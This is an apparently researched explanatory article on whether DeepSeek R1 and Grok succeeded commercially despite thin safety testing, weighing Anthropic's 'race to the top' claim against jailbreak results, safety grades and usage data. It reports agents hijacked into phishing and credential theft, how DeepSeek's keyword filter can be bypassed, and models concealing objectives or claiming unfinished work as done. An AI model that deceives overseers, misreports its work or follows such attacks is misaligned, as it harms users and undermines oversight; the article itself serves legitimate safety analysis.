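# Commercial success of AI models released with minimal safeguards

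## What is the claim that rivals must match a safety leader?

According to the "race to the top" theory, when a company that builds advanced AI models is more careful about safety than its rivals and also succeeds commercially, the rivals come under pressure to match its safety practices. Those practices include testing a model before release, publishing the test results, training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and following internal rules about when a model can be released. If the theory is right, competition leads companies to adopt some safety practices that regulators would otherwise have to require.

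DeepSeek's R1 model and xAI's chatbot Grok look like counterexamples, because both gained users quickly although their companies had published little safety testing. If customers punish carelessness, it should hurt these two products commercially.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model, so DeepSeek cannot enforce safeguards on every copy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that DeepSeek had joined three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers Grok both inside his social network X and separately, and has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026.

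Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the company whose safety practices rivals are supposed to match. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI colleagues founded it in 2021, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes Amodei as a researcher at OpenAI who grew worried that market incentives could undermine safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public. Most statements of the race to the top come from Anthropic itself, which gains if buyers believe its product is the safe one.

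### The theory in Anthropic's words

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as a company value. The goal is that developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". This is an aim that could fail, but the same passage also makes a claim about the present, that reliable and secure systems are a shared responsibility, "and the market agrees". The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which companies rush out products without minding the risks, as Fortune (2025) summarised Amodei's view.

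Amodei explained the mechanism at more length in late 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. In his account, Anthropic adopts a practice it thinks is responsible, and other companies copy it, some because it inspires them and some because they do not want to look worse. Anthropic then loses any advantage the practice gave it and has to find a new one, and the process repeats. Amodei's main example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He said that Anthropic had an interpretability team from early on and told applicants who came for that reason to let the other companies know, and that other companies soon formed teams of their own.

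This example fits poorly with the view that customers drive the process. Amodei said in the same interview that after three or four years, interpretability still had no commercial application, so rivals cannot have copied it to win back lost buyers. If his account is right, they copied it to help their recruitment and reputation.

A second example is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic first published its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Looking back on it, Anthropic (2026) described the race to the top as a situation in which companies have reason to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. It had hoped that similar policies would become voluntary industry standards or feed into law, which again has little to do with sales.

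Commercial results matter to the version of this claim in Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which aims to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially" and to make safety something on which AI companies compete. The first aim requires only that care and commercial success be compatible, and Anthropic's own growth is decent evidence that they are. The second requires that safety attract customers. Anthropic's growth doesn't establish this, because a company can be both careful and successful without its care having caused its success.

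### How customers are supposed to enforce it

Some in the business press and at Anthropic accept the customer version of the theory. The headline of Kahn's profile, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, credits the company's stance with helping it win over big business. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that putting safety first had reassured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models carry less risk than competitors', although the article also suggests that talking so much about danger may be part of the company's problem.

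For customers to force a careless company to change, four things have to be true:

1. Buyers can see that one product is safer than another.
2. They care enough about the difference to act on it.
3. The careless company loses more from the missing sales than it saves by being careless.
4. It responds by improving its safety, and not by cutting its prices or in some other way.

A break at any point stops the pressure, so each needs a closer look.

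It is easy to confuse what a company tested, what it published, and how its model behaved. A company can test heavily and publish almost nothing, or publish a long system card (the document that reports a model's safety tests) for a model that later misbehaves in public. A model that was tested very little may cause no trouble in ordinary use. Buyers learn about a model's behaviour from experience and the news, but they learn about testing only from what the company chooses to publish, and few buyers read it.

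Even the developer may not know how safe its model is, and a customer comparing two chatbots has much less information. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies had given ambiguous results. Anthropic also warns in its share prospectus that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) may decline (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

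Some customers clearly care how an AI company behaves. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department stopped using Claude. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart within days. This is only weak evidence of demand for more thorough testing, because the new users were reacting to a much-publicised political stand over military use. The dispute also gave other customers a reason to stay away. Nolan noted a warning in the prospectus that it could lead buyers to delay or forgo purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts.

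**Losing more than carelessness saves.** This is a matter of arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of customers who leave because of weak safety, *m* the yearly profit on each, and *C* what the company saves in a year by doing less. Carelessness costs the company money only if

*m* × *n* > *C*.

Suppose a company has 10 million paying customers, earns $100 a year from each, and saves $50 million a year by skipping careful testing. It ends up worse off only if more than 500,000 customers (5%) leave for that reason. If 2% leave, the company still gains from skipping the testing, even though those customers cared about it. For a free product, *m* may be close to zero, and the company can then lose many users with little financial loss.

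Skipping safeguards also saves time. At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. This was shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". The saving may well grow. Anthropic found the safeguards it switched on in May 2025 affordable, but expected that one company acting alone might be unable to put in place those needed for more capable models. As safeguards become more expensive, a company that skips them would have to lose more customers before doing so stopped being profitable.

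A company that loses sales to a safer rival can respond without improving safety, by lowering its prices, adding features, or seeking buyers who do not mind weaker safeguards. It can also publish a more reassuring safety document without changing the model, which would look like a race to the top if progress were measured by counting documents.

DeepSeek and Grok mainly test whether buyers care about safety and whether the lost sales outweigh the savings. Both products' failings got heavy press coverage, so many buyers had at least some chance to see a difference. How a company responds to losing customers over safety can be observed only where it has lost some. Price, quality and convenience are confounders in both cases, because they also affect which model people choose. A user who stays with a cheap product with weak safeguards may be indifferent to safety, or may care about it but care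 more about price, and user numbers can't distinguish between the two.

### A strong claim and a weak one

How much the two cases prove depends on what the theory predicts. The strong version predicts that careless developers will shrink or stay small until they become more careful. One careless developer that prospers for long enough is a counterexample. That period needs a limit, because otherwise a defender of the theory can always say that the losses are still to come. R1 has been out for nearly two years and Grok for three, which is a long time in this industry.

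The weak version of the claim is only that carelessness about safety somewhat reduces a developer's commercial success. DeepSeek could have gained tens of millions of users and still have gained fewer than it would have with more care. Refuting this would require knowing how the same product, at the same price, would have done with better safety practices, which nobody can observe directly. The next best evidence would come from a sudden change, such as a public safety failure, that does not affect the product's price or quality.

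It is unclear whether Anthropic holds the strong version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explained that the policy Anthropic rewrote in February 2026 rests on the worry that a company which slows down for safety could fall behind others that do not. Anyone convinced that careless developers lose would have little reason to worry about that. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough without also slowing the growth of the models' abilities.

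The weak version is easier to believe, but less follows from it. A small penalty gives every developer some reason to be safer without ensuring that any particular developer is safe enough. If a single careless company could cause the worst harms, a high average level of care across the industry would not be enough to prevent them.

### Pressure that does not come from customers

Sales figures are evidence about only part of the theory, because rivals may copy a safety leader for reasons unrelated to sales.

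Competition for staff is one such reason, as in Amodei's interpretability story. Researchers who can choose their employer may prefer a company that takes safety seriously, and its competitors then have to offer something similar. This pressure is strongest among companies that hire from the same pool. It probably affects DeepSeek less, since DeepSeek recruits mostly in China.

Norms can put pressure on companies without anyone changing jobs. Amodei said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor". Once several companies have published a safety framework, a company without one stands out. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. They also pointed to a clause in the 2026 policy that puts the same pressure on Anthropic, under which it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's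 protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

Investors could push rivals toward more safety or less. They have reason to fear lawsuits and disasters, and Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But investors also pay for growth. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described an unregulated contest for market share and investors' cash as a recipe for the worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning it.

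Regulators can require every company to adopt a safeguard that one company introduced voluntarily. A safety leader helps them by showing that the safeguard is feasible and by supplying a text to adapt. Anthropic says frameworks like its own helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for further legislation. But the physicist Max Tegmark, a long-standing campaigner on AI risk, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling meaningful regulation. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law.

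Any of these channels might lead a company to improve its safety practices while its sales were booming. Checking whether that happened at DeepSeek or xAI requires looking at their testing, documents and models' behaviour.

### What "market share" measures

Sales and usage are the right evidence for the customer version of the claim, but "market share" can refer to at least five different totals, which often give different results.

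| Measure | What it counts | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | New installations of an app | Includes people who try it once and leave |
| Daily or monthly users | People who open the product in that period | One question counts as much as a day's work |
| Website visits | Traffic to the product's site, usually an outside estimate | Leaves out apps and use through other companies' software |
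| Tokens processed | The volume of text that models read and write | A few heavy automated users can dominate it |
| Revenue | Money from customers | Makes free and cheap products look small |

Companies count and sell the use of a model in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. App Store rankings reflect recent downloads, so a newcomer can lead the chart for a week while an older rival has many times as many users.

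How successful DeepSeek and Grok appear depends a good deal on the measure. When a business runs R1 on its own computers, DeepSeek records no visits, processes no tokens and earns nothing, so its own figures understate how widely the model is used. Grok's figures depend on whether they include people who use it inside X or only those who use its separate app and website.

A product can also gain users but lose share if it grows more slowly than its market, and the market for chatbots has grown very fast since 2022. For example, if a chatbot grows from 20 million monthly users to 30 million while the total for all chatbots grows from 100 million to 300 million, its share drops from 20% to 10%. Many people also use more than one chatbot, so shares of users can add up to more than 100%, and a person who starts using Claude has not necessarily stopped using Grok.

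A company can therefore gain users even if a safety failure hurt its business, or lose market share for reasons other than safety. A better comparison uses the same measure for the company and for rivals that had no such failure, in the weeks before and after it.

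## How thin were the safety testing and documentation behind DeepSeek R1 and Grok?

DeepSeek and xAI released their models with almost no public evidence of safety testing. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 contained no safety results, and xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Both companies published safety results later. DeepSeek's own tests suggest that R1 was about as safe as leading American models when people used it through DeepSeek's service, but far easier to misuse when they ran their own copies.

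### What DeepSeek published with R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025), the preprint that accompanied the model, describes how DeepSeek trained it to reason through problems step by step. DeepSeek did this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The preprint gives scores for mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and writing, but it has no section on safety and no results from safety tests.

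DeepSeek did give R1 some safety training in the last of four training stages, when it rewarded the model for harmless answers as well as helpful ones. DeepSeek reported that R1 then scored lower than V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, mainly because R1 refused some questions after this "safety RL" (reinforcement learning). DeepSeek also released six smaller models alongside R1, which it made by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. It did no reinforcement learning on them afterwards, so they didn't get this safety training.

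According to Tech Monitor, DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese firms that signed a safety commitment with a government ministry in late 2024 and pledged to conduct safety testing. DeepSeek could have kept that pledge without anyone outside the company knowing.

The first public test results came from outside DeepSeek, and within weeks of R1's release they showed that it was easy to misuse. On 2 February 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported that every jailbreak in one group's tests of R1 had worked. An academic study from April, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts and seemed much less safe than V3. In the same study, jailbreaks written by R1 worked on R1 itself and on models from Google and Meta.

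### The safety report DeepSeek added for *Nature*

In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek added details about the training data and safety. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued that it is very hard to judge whether companies' systems pose risks unless they share such information.

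The safety report is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It describes a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, in two steps:

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in risky conversations, and flags any match.
2. The system sends flagged exchanges to V3, together with 11 written standards. If V3 judges that R1's answer breaks one of them, the system withdraws the answer.

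This design saves money because V3 reads only the flagged exchanges, but a harmful request containing none of the listed words never reaches V3. The standards cover weapons, fraud, self-harm and similar dangers. One of them also requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, so some withdrawn answers may be politically unwelcome rather than dangerous.

To measure the filter's effect, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, such as drugs, privacy violations and religious discrimination, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refused. When DeepSeek had people check a sample, they agreed with GPT-4o more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek also tested its questions with jailbreaks attached, drawn at random from a collection of 2,232, and ran HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests on which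 a higher score means a safer model.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers under jailbreak | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 35.0 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 89.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 83.3 |
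| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 84.0 |

The American models' figures include the effects of any filters their developers ran, so the fair comparison for someone using DeepSeek's app is with filtered R1. Filtered R1 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o1, partly because it refused more than a quarter of the questions, while Claude refused fewer than one in 25. When jailbreak prompts were used, filtered R1 refused 87.3% of them.

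Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to direct questions about as often as GPT-4o did. When DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages, R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points, GPT-4o 75.2% and Claude 88.3%. In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues rated R1's safety without the filter as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That rating is reasonable for direct questions but much too generous for jailbreaks, where unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

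DeepSeek traced much of R1's low HarmBench score of 35.0 to copyright. R1 supplied the lyrics of a well-known song when asked, for example, which the benchmark counts as a failure. R1 also shows users its reasoning, which can contain material that the final answer leaves out. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0. The jailbreak result is more worrying than the HarmBench score because DeepSeek's own questions dealt mostly with crime, discrimination and harm to people.

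These results do not show what DeepSeek knew when it released R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and DeepSeek copied some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April, so DeepSeek did at least part of the work after R1's release. It may have run earlier tests and kept them private, or it may have run very few.

The report also covers only one kind of risk. DeepSeek tested whether R1 would produce objectionable content, but not whether it could carry out a cyberattack largely by itself or give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Safety frameworks such as Anthropic's deal mainly with abilities like these. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* faults the *Nature* paper for limited safety evaluations and for leaving open who is accountable for what the model generates.

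### Copies without the filter

The filter runs on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download R1 don't get it, and a company that offers R1 to its own customers has to build its own. DeepSeek recommended that companies do this, but only eight months after releasing the model. In DeepSeek's test, jailbreaks produced unsafe answers about 4.3% of the time on its own service and about 85.9% of the time on R1 without the filter.

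Downloaded copies of R1 have no filter because the model is open-weight, but that does not explain why R1 itself resisted jailbreaks so poorly. V3 is also open-weight, and without a filter it gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts, less than half of R1's rate. Both models started from the same base, so the difference probably comes from the later training, in which DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning.

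Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run the same test on their models with every filter removed, so R1's training may look worse by comparison than it was. This makes little difference to anyone choosing a product, because those companies' customers always get the model and the filters together.

An open-weight developer also can't correct mistakes in copies people have already downloaded, so they can keep using an old model even if DeepSeek releases a better version. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that people could retrain a public model in ways that weaken its built-in protections.

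### The US government's tests

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, published its own comparison of three DeepSeek models (the original R1, an updated R1 known as R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on the DeepSeek models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

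When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks by using software such as email, and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as those built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

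CAISI is not a neutral tester. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the work as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is fair to measure but has little to do with jailbreaks or hijacking. The announcement presented the growth in downloads of DeepSeek's models, nearly tenfold or more since January, as a national security concern.

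The jailbreak finding is nevertheless credible. DeepSeek had reported two weeks earlier that unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the company's own jailbreak prompts, and the *Thoughtology* study had reported similar results in April. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the prompts and scoring differed, but a Chinese developer and an American government agency had little reason to exaggerate in the same direction. The size of the gap is less certain because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than two months after R1-0528, which gave its developer longer to work on safeguards.

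CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, but published no results on jailbreaks or hijacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only ability and cost. It put V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and found it cheaper to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months before it on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which were never made public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A developer that chooses its own safety tests can similarly make its model look safer than it is, even without intending to.

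*Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, found V4 Pro's safeguards brittle. People with little skill can reuse a single working jailbreak for many harmful requests, and it will keep working on downloaded copies, which DeepSeek cannot patch.

### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, in the same week that an earlier version of Grok made headlines for praising Hitler. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that leading companies usually publish a system card with a new model, and that xAI had published none for Grok 4 or for earlier versions. xAI did not answer questions about whether a card existed.

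This seemed inconsistent with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which xAI signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments include disclosing what a model can do, what people should not use it for, and how the developer assessed its risks. By comparison, DeepSeek's pledge in China concerned testing.

Researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Barak said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, and that even R1 "at least sometimes requires jailbreak". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless"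 and a break with the practice of other major developers.

Both critics worked for competitors, and Barak admitted hesitating to comment for that reason. Their complaint about the missing card was correct and easy to check. The claims about Grok's behaviour rested on informal trials, as did those of an anonymous researcher on the LessWrong forum who found "no meaningful safety guardrails". Marks also claimed that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release, which no outsider could know.

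Dan Hendrycks, a director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that this was false and that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so he did not answer the charge of not publishing, and it remained unclear how good the tests were. Soon after release, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Testing a range of political questions before launch would probably have revealed this. xAI said that it had changed the model's instructions in response, and it posted the details online.

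xAI did publish a model card for Grok 4 later, dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the release. It reports tests of whether the model would help with harmful requests, how often it was dishonest, and how much it knew about subjects such as biology that could be put to dangerous use. The card makes Hendrycks's account more believable, although a document from August cannot settle which tests came before July.

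A year later xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, seems to have repeated the omission. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the company launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became generally available the same day with a detailed system card, which described faults such as the model claiming to have done work it had not. Park's report comes from a small trade outlet. It describes the launch, so SpaceXAI may have published a card later, as it did for Grok 4.

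Better evidence exists on how Grok 4.5 behaves. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. Grok 4.5 could be jailbroken for less than $300, but so could Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

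### How the two companies compare with others

Late documentation was common in 2025. Nolan reported that Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their system cards, and Al-Sibai quoted Marks as acknowledging that both companies "have issues." A card published after launch doesn't help anyone who buys on launch day. After xAI published its card in August, its lapse with Grok 4 looked more like Google's and OpenAI's than it had in July. The main remaining difference was that xAI had no record of publishing cards for earlier models.

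The gap is much wider when graders assess whole companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of outside experts grade AI developers twice a year. It intends the grades to put reputational pressure on the companies, according to its *AI Safety Index* (2026). On its scale, where 4.3 is an A+ and 0 an F, Anthropic came first among nine companies in the summer of 2026 with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, both an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

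The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) already found a clear divide between those top three and the rest, including xAI and DeepSeek. xAI then fell from fourth to seventh in the full *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The French company Mistral came last, below DeepSeek, so failing grades are not limited to Chinese developers and Musk's company.

The panel grades companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for extreme risks, governance and information sharing. eWeek cautioned that the scores do not certify how safe any particular model is in use. Google DeepMind, for example, earned the third-highest score the same month FAR.AI found Gemini 3.1 Pro cheap to jailbreak.

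Newer measures test models' behaviour directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including under common jailbreaks, while still answering harmless ones. A day later, Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported large differences in how safely leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This is consistent with DeepSeek's own results, although the tracker covers far newer models than R1.

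### How far "minimal safeguards" fits each model

"Minimal safeguards" is accurate for downloaded copies of R1 but describes R1 on DeepSeek's own service poorly, at least once the filter was running. DeepSeek has not said when it switched the filter on. "Minimal published testing" is accurate for R1 until September 2025, when DeepSeek published a fairly detailed report on harmful content, though nothing comparable on dangerous abilities.

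xAI published minimal testing of Grok 4 in the first six weeks after its release, and how much it tested the model beforehand is still unknown. Early, informal evidence mostly suggests that Grok 4's safeguards were weak. The stronger evidence, from 2026, is about a later model, Grok 4.5. Its safeguards were also weak, but they were no easier to break for $300 than those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was much better documented.

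Because of these differences, Grok's sales are a better test than DeepSeek's of whether customers punish a careless developer. Nearly all Grok users got the product as xAI chose to run it. People who kept using DeepSeek's app may have seen nothing unsafe in it, so their loyalty is poor evidence that they would tolerate an unsafe product. Businesses that ran their own copies of R1 did take on a model with weak safeguards, but they could add their own filter.

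## How widely was DeepSeek adopted, and did the adoption last?

DeepSeek's chatbot attracted a huge audience in early 2025 and lost much of it within six months, though it stayed far more popular than it had been before R1. In 2026 it had a small share of chatbot users worldwide, but it was the third-largest AI app in China, and a DeepSeek model led the rankings on a marketplace for software developers. There is no clear sign that people left because of a safety report, though most of the figures are too coarse to show a small loss.

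### The launch

Traffic to DeepSeek's website was growing quickly even before R1. TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*, using estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb, reported 88,200 visits on 9 November 2024 and 1 million on 29 December, three weeks before R1 came out. Daily visits then rose to 8.2 million on 25 January 2025 and 49 million on 28 January.

Ariel (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* that people had downloaded DeepSeek's app more than a million times by 24 January. China accounted for 35% of the iPhone downloads and the United States for 15%. On Google's app store, Algeria and Egypt both had more downloads than the United States. That weekend, DeepSeek ranked second in the US App Store, while neither Claude nor Grok was in the top 500. Within days, DeepSeek replaced ChatGPT in first place.

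Many people who downloaded the app went on to use it. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2025), a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that DeepSeek reached 10 million users in 20 days, half the time ChatGPT took. By February it was the second most used AI app on phones, with about 15% as many users as ChatGPT. Its users spent slightly more time in the app each week than Claude's did, but much less than ChatGPT's.

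Daily visits to DeepSeek's website soon fell from their peak, to 40.8 million on 29 January, 34.1 million on 30 January and 29.2 million on 31 January, a drop of 40% in three days. ChatGPT's visits also slipped over those days, to 121.9 million on 31 January. DeepSeek still had more than three times as many visits that day as on 25 January, so a large part of the new audience stayed after the initial curiosity faded.

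### Website visits up to August 2025

The most thorough account of the following months is *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. It uses Similarweb's monthly estimates of visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services between April 2024 and August 2025.

Visits to the Chinese services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share of all visits rose from 3% to 13%. DeepSeek accounted for most of this growth. It did not take visits from other Chinese services, which kept growing, as did the American services.

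By August the Chinese services' share of visits had dropped from 13% to about 6%, while the American services had roughly 93%. Total visits had reached almost 8.2 billion a month, so the Chinese services received about 500 million, a third fewer than in February but more than three times as many as in December. DeepSeek's early gains therefore shrank both because people visited it less and because the rest of the market grew.

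DeepSeek lost more than the Chinese total shows, because the other Chinese services were growing. The Decoder's *Gemini still lags behind ChatGPT on the web*, covering a16z's August 2025 ranking, reported that DeepSeek had fallen more than 40% on the web and 22% on mobile from its February peak. Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity grew steadily over the same period. DeepSeek's app users were apparently more likely to stay than people who only visited the website.

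Chinese services' share of visits also varied widely between countries. In 2025 they had more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11. Their share rose from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen, but only from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. Wang and Siler-Evans found larger gains in poorer countries and in countries with close ties to China. The correlation with GDP per person was weak (−0.25), so income accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries.

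These figures leave out phone apps, privately run copies of a model, and use through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to a model. API sales brought in about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Wang and Siler-Evans, so website visits are a poor measure of business use. Leaving out privately run copies understates the Chinese share, because DeepSeek and several of its Chinese rivals release open-weight models while the leading American companies mostly do not. RAND also could not check how Similarweb samples web traffic.

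The blog Conversable Economist described the study as showing a noticeable but not overwhelming effect. That is a fair summary for people who visit chatbot websites, but it would be premature for developers, because their use of DeepSeek grew most after the study ended.

### Chatbot users worldwide in 2026

DeepSeek was the third most downloaded AI app of 2025, behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth*. But its share of monthly users was less than 5% at the end of May 2026, based on Sensor Tower estimates reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, while Grok, Perplexity and Meta AI each had less than 5%. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimates how many different people use each AI assistant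 through its app or website in a month.

In January 2025, Claude was outside the App Store's top 500 while DeepSeek was near the top, but 16 months later Claude had more than twice DeepSeek's share of users. The race to the top theory would predict this if customers prefer the safety leader. But the dispute with the Defense Department had drawn new users to Claude in early 2026, and *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) also attributed Claude's growth to rapid adoption among professional users. Neither is evidence that people compared the two companies' safety tests.

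However, Sensor Tower's figure for DeepSeek is probably too low. ChatGPT's 46.4% share represented about 1.1 billion people, which implies about 2.4 billion users across all assistants, counting a person once for each assistant they used. DeepSeek's 5% share would then be about 120 million users worldwide, but the Chinese research firm QuestMobile counted 130 million monthly users of DeepSeek's app in China alone in the first half of 2026. Sensor Tower's mobile data do not cover the Chinese app stores where most people in China get their apps, which would explain the discrepancy. Its "worldwide" share is best read as a figure for the world outside China.

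DeepSeek does better when measured by time spent. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. The report does not give DeepSeek's share, and ChatGPT must account for most of the total, since Huang put ChatGPT use at about 215 minutes per user per month. But the combined figure does suggest that DeepSeek's remaining users are active.

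Outside China, then, DeepSeek kept some of the consumers it won in early 2025, but not enough to make it a leading chatbot there.

### Users inside China

DeepSeek drew a larger share of its web traffic from China as its audience elsewhere shrank. China's share was 21% in January 2025, according to a16z, and 33.5% in a16z's March 2026 ranking, as reported by the South Korean outlet Digital Today. The American share fell from 9% to 6.6%.

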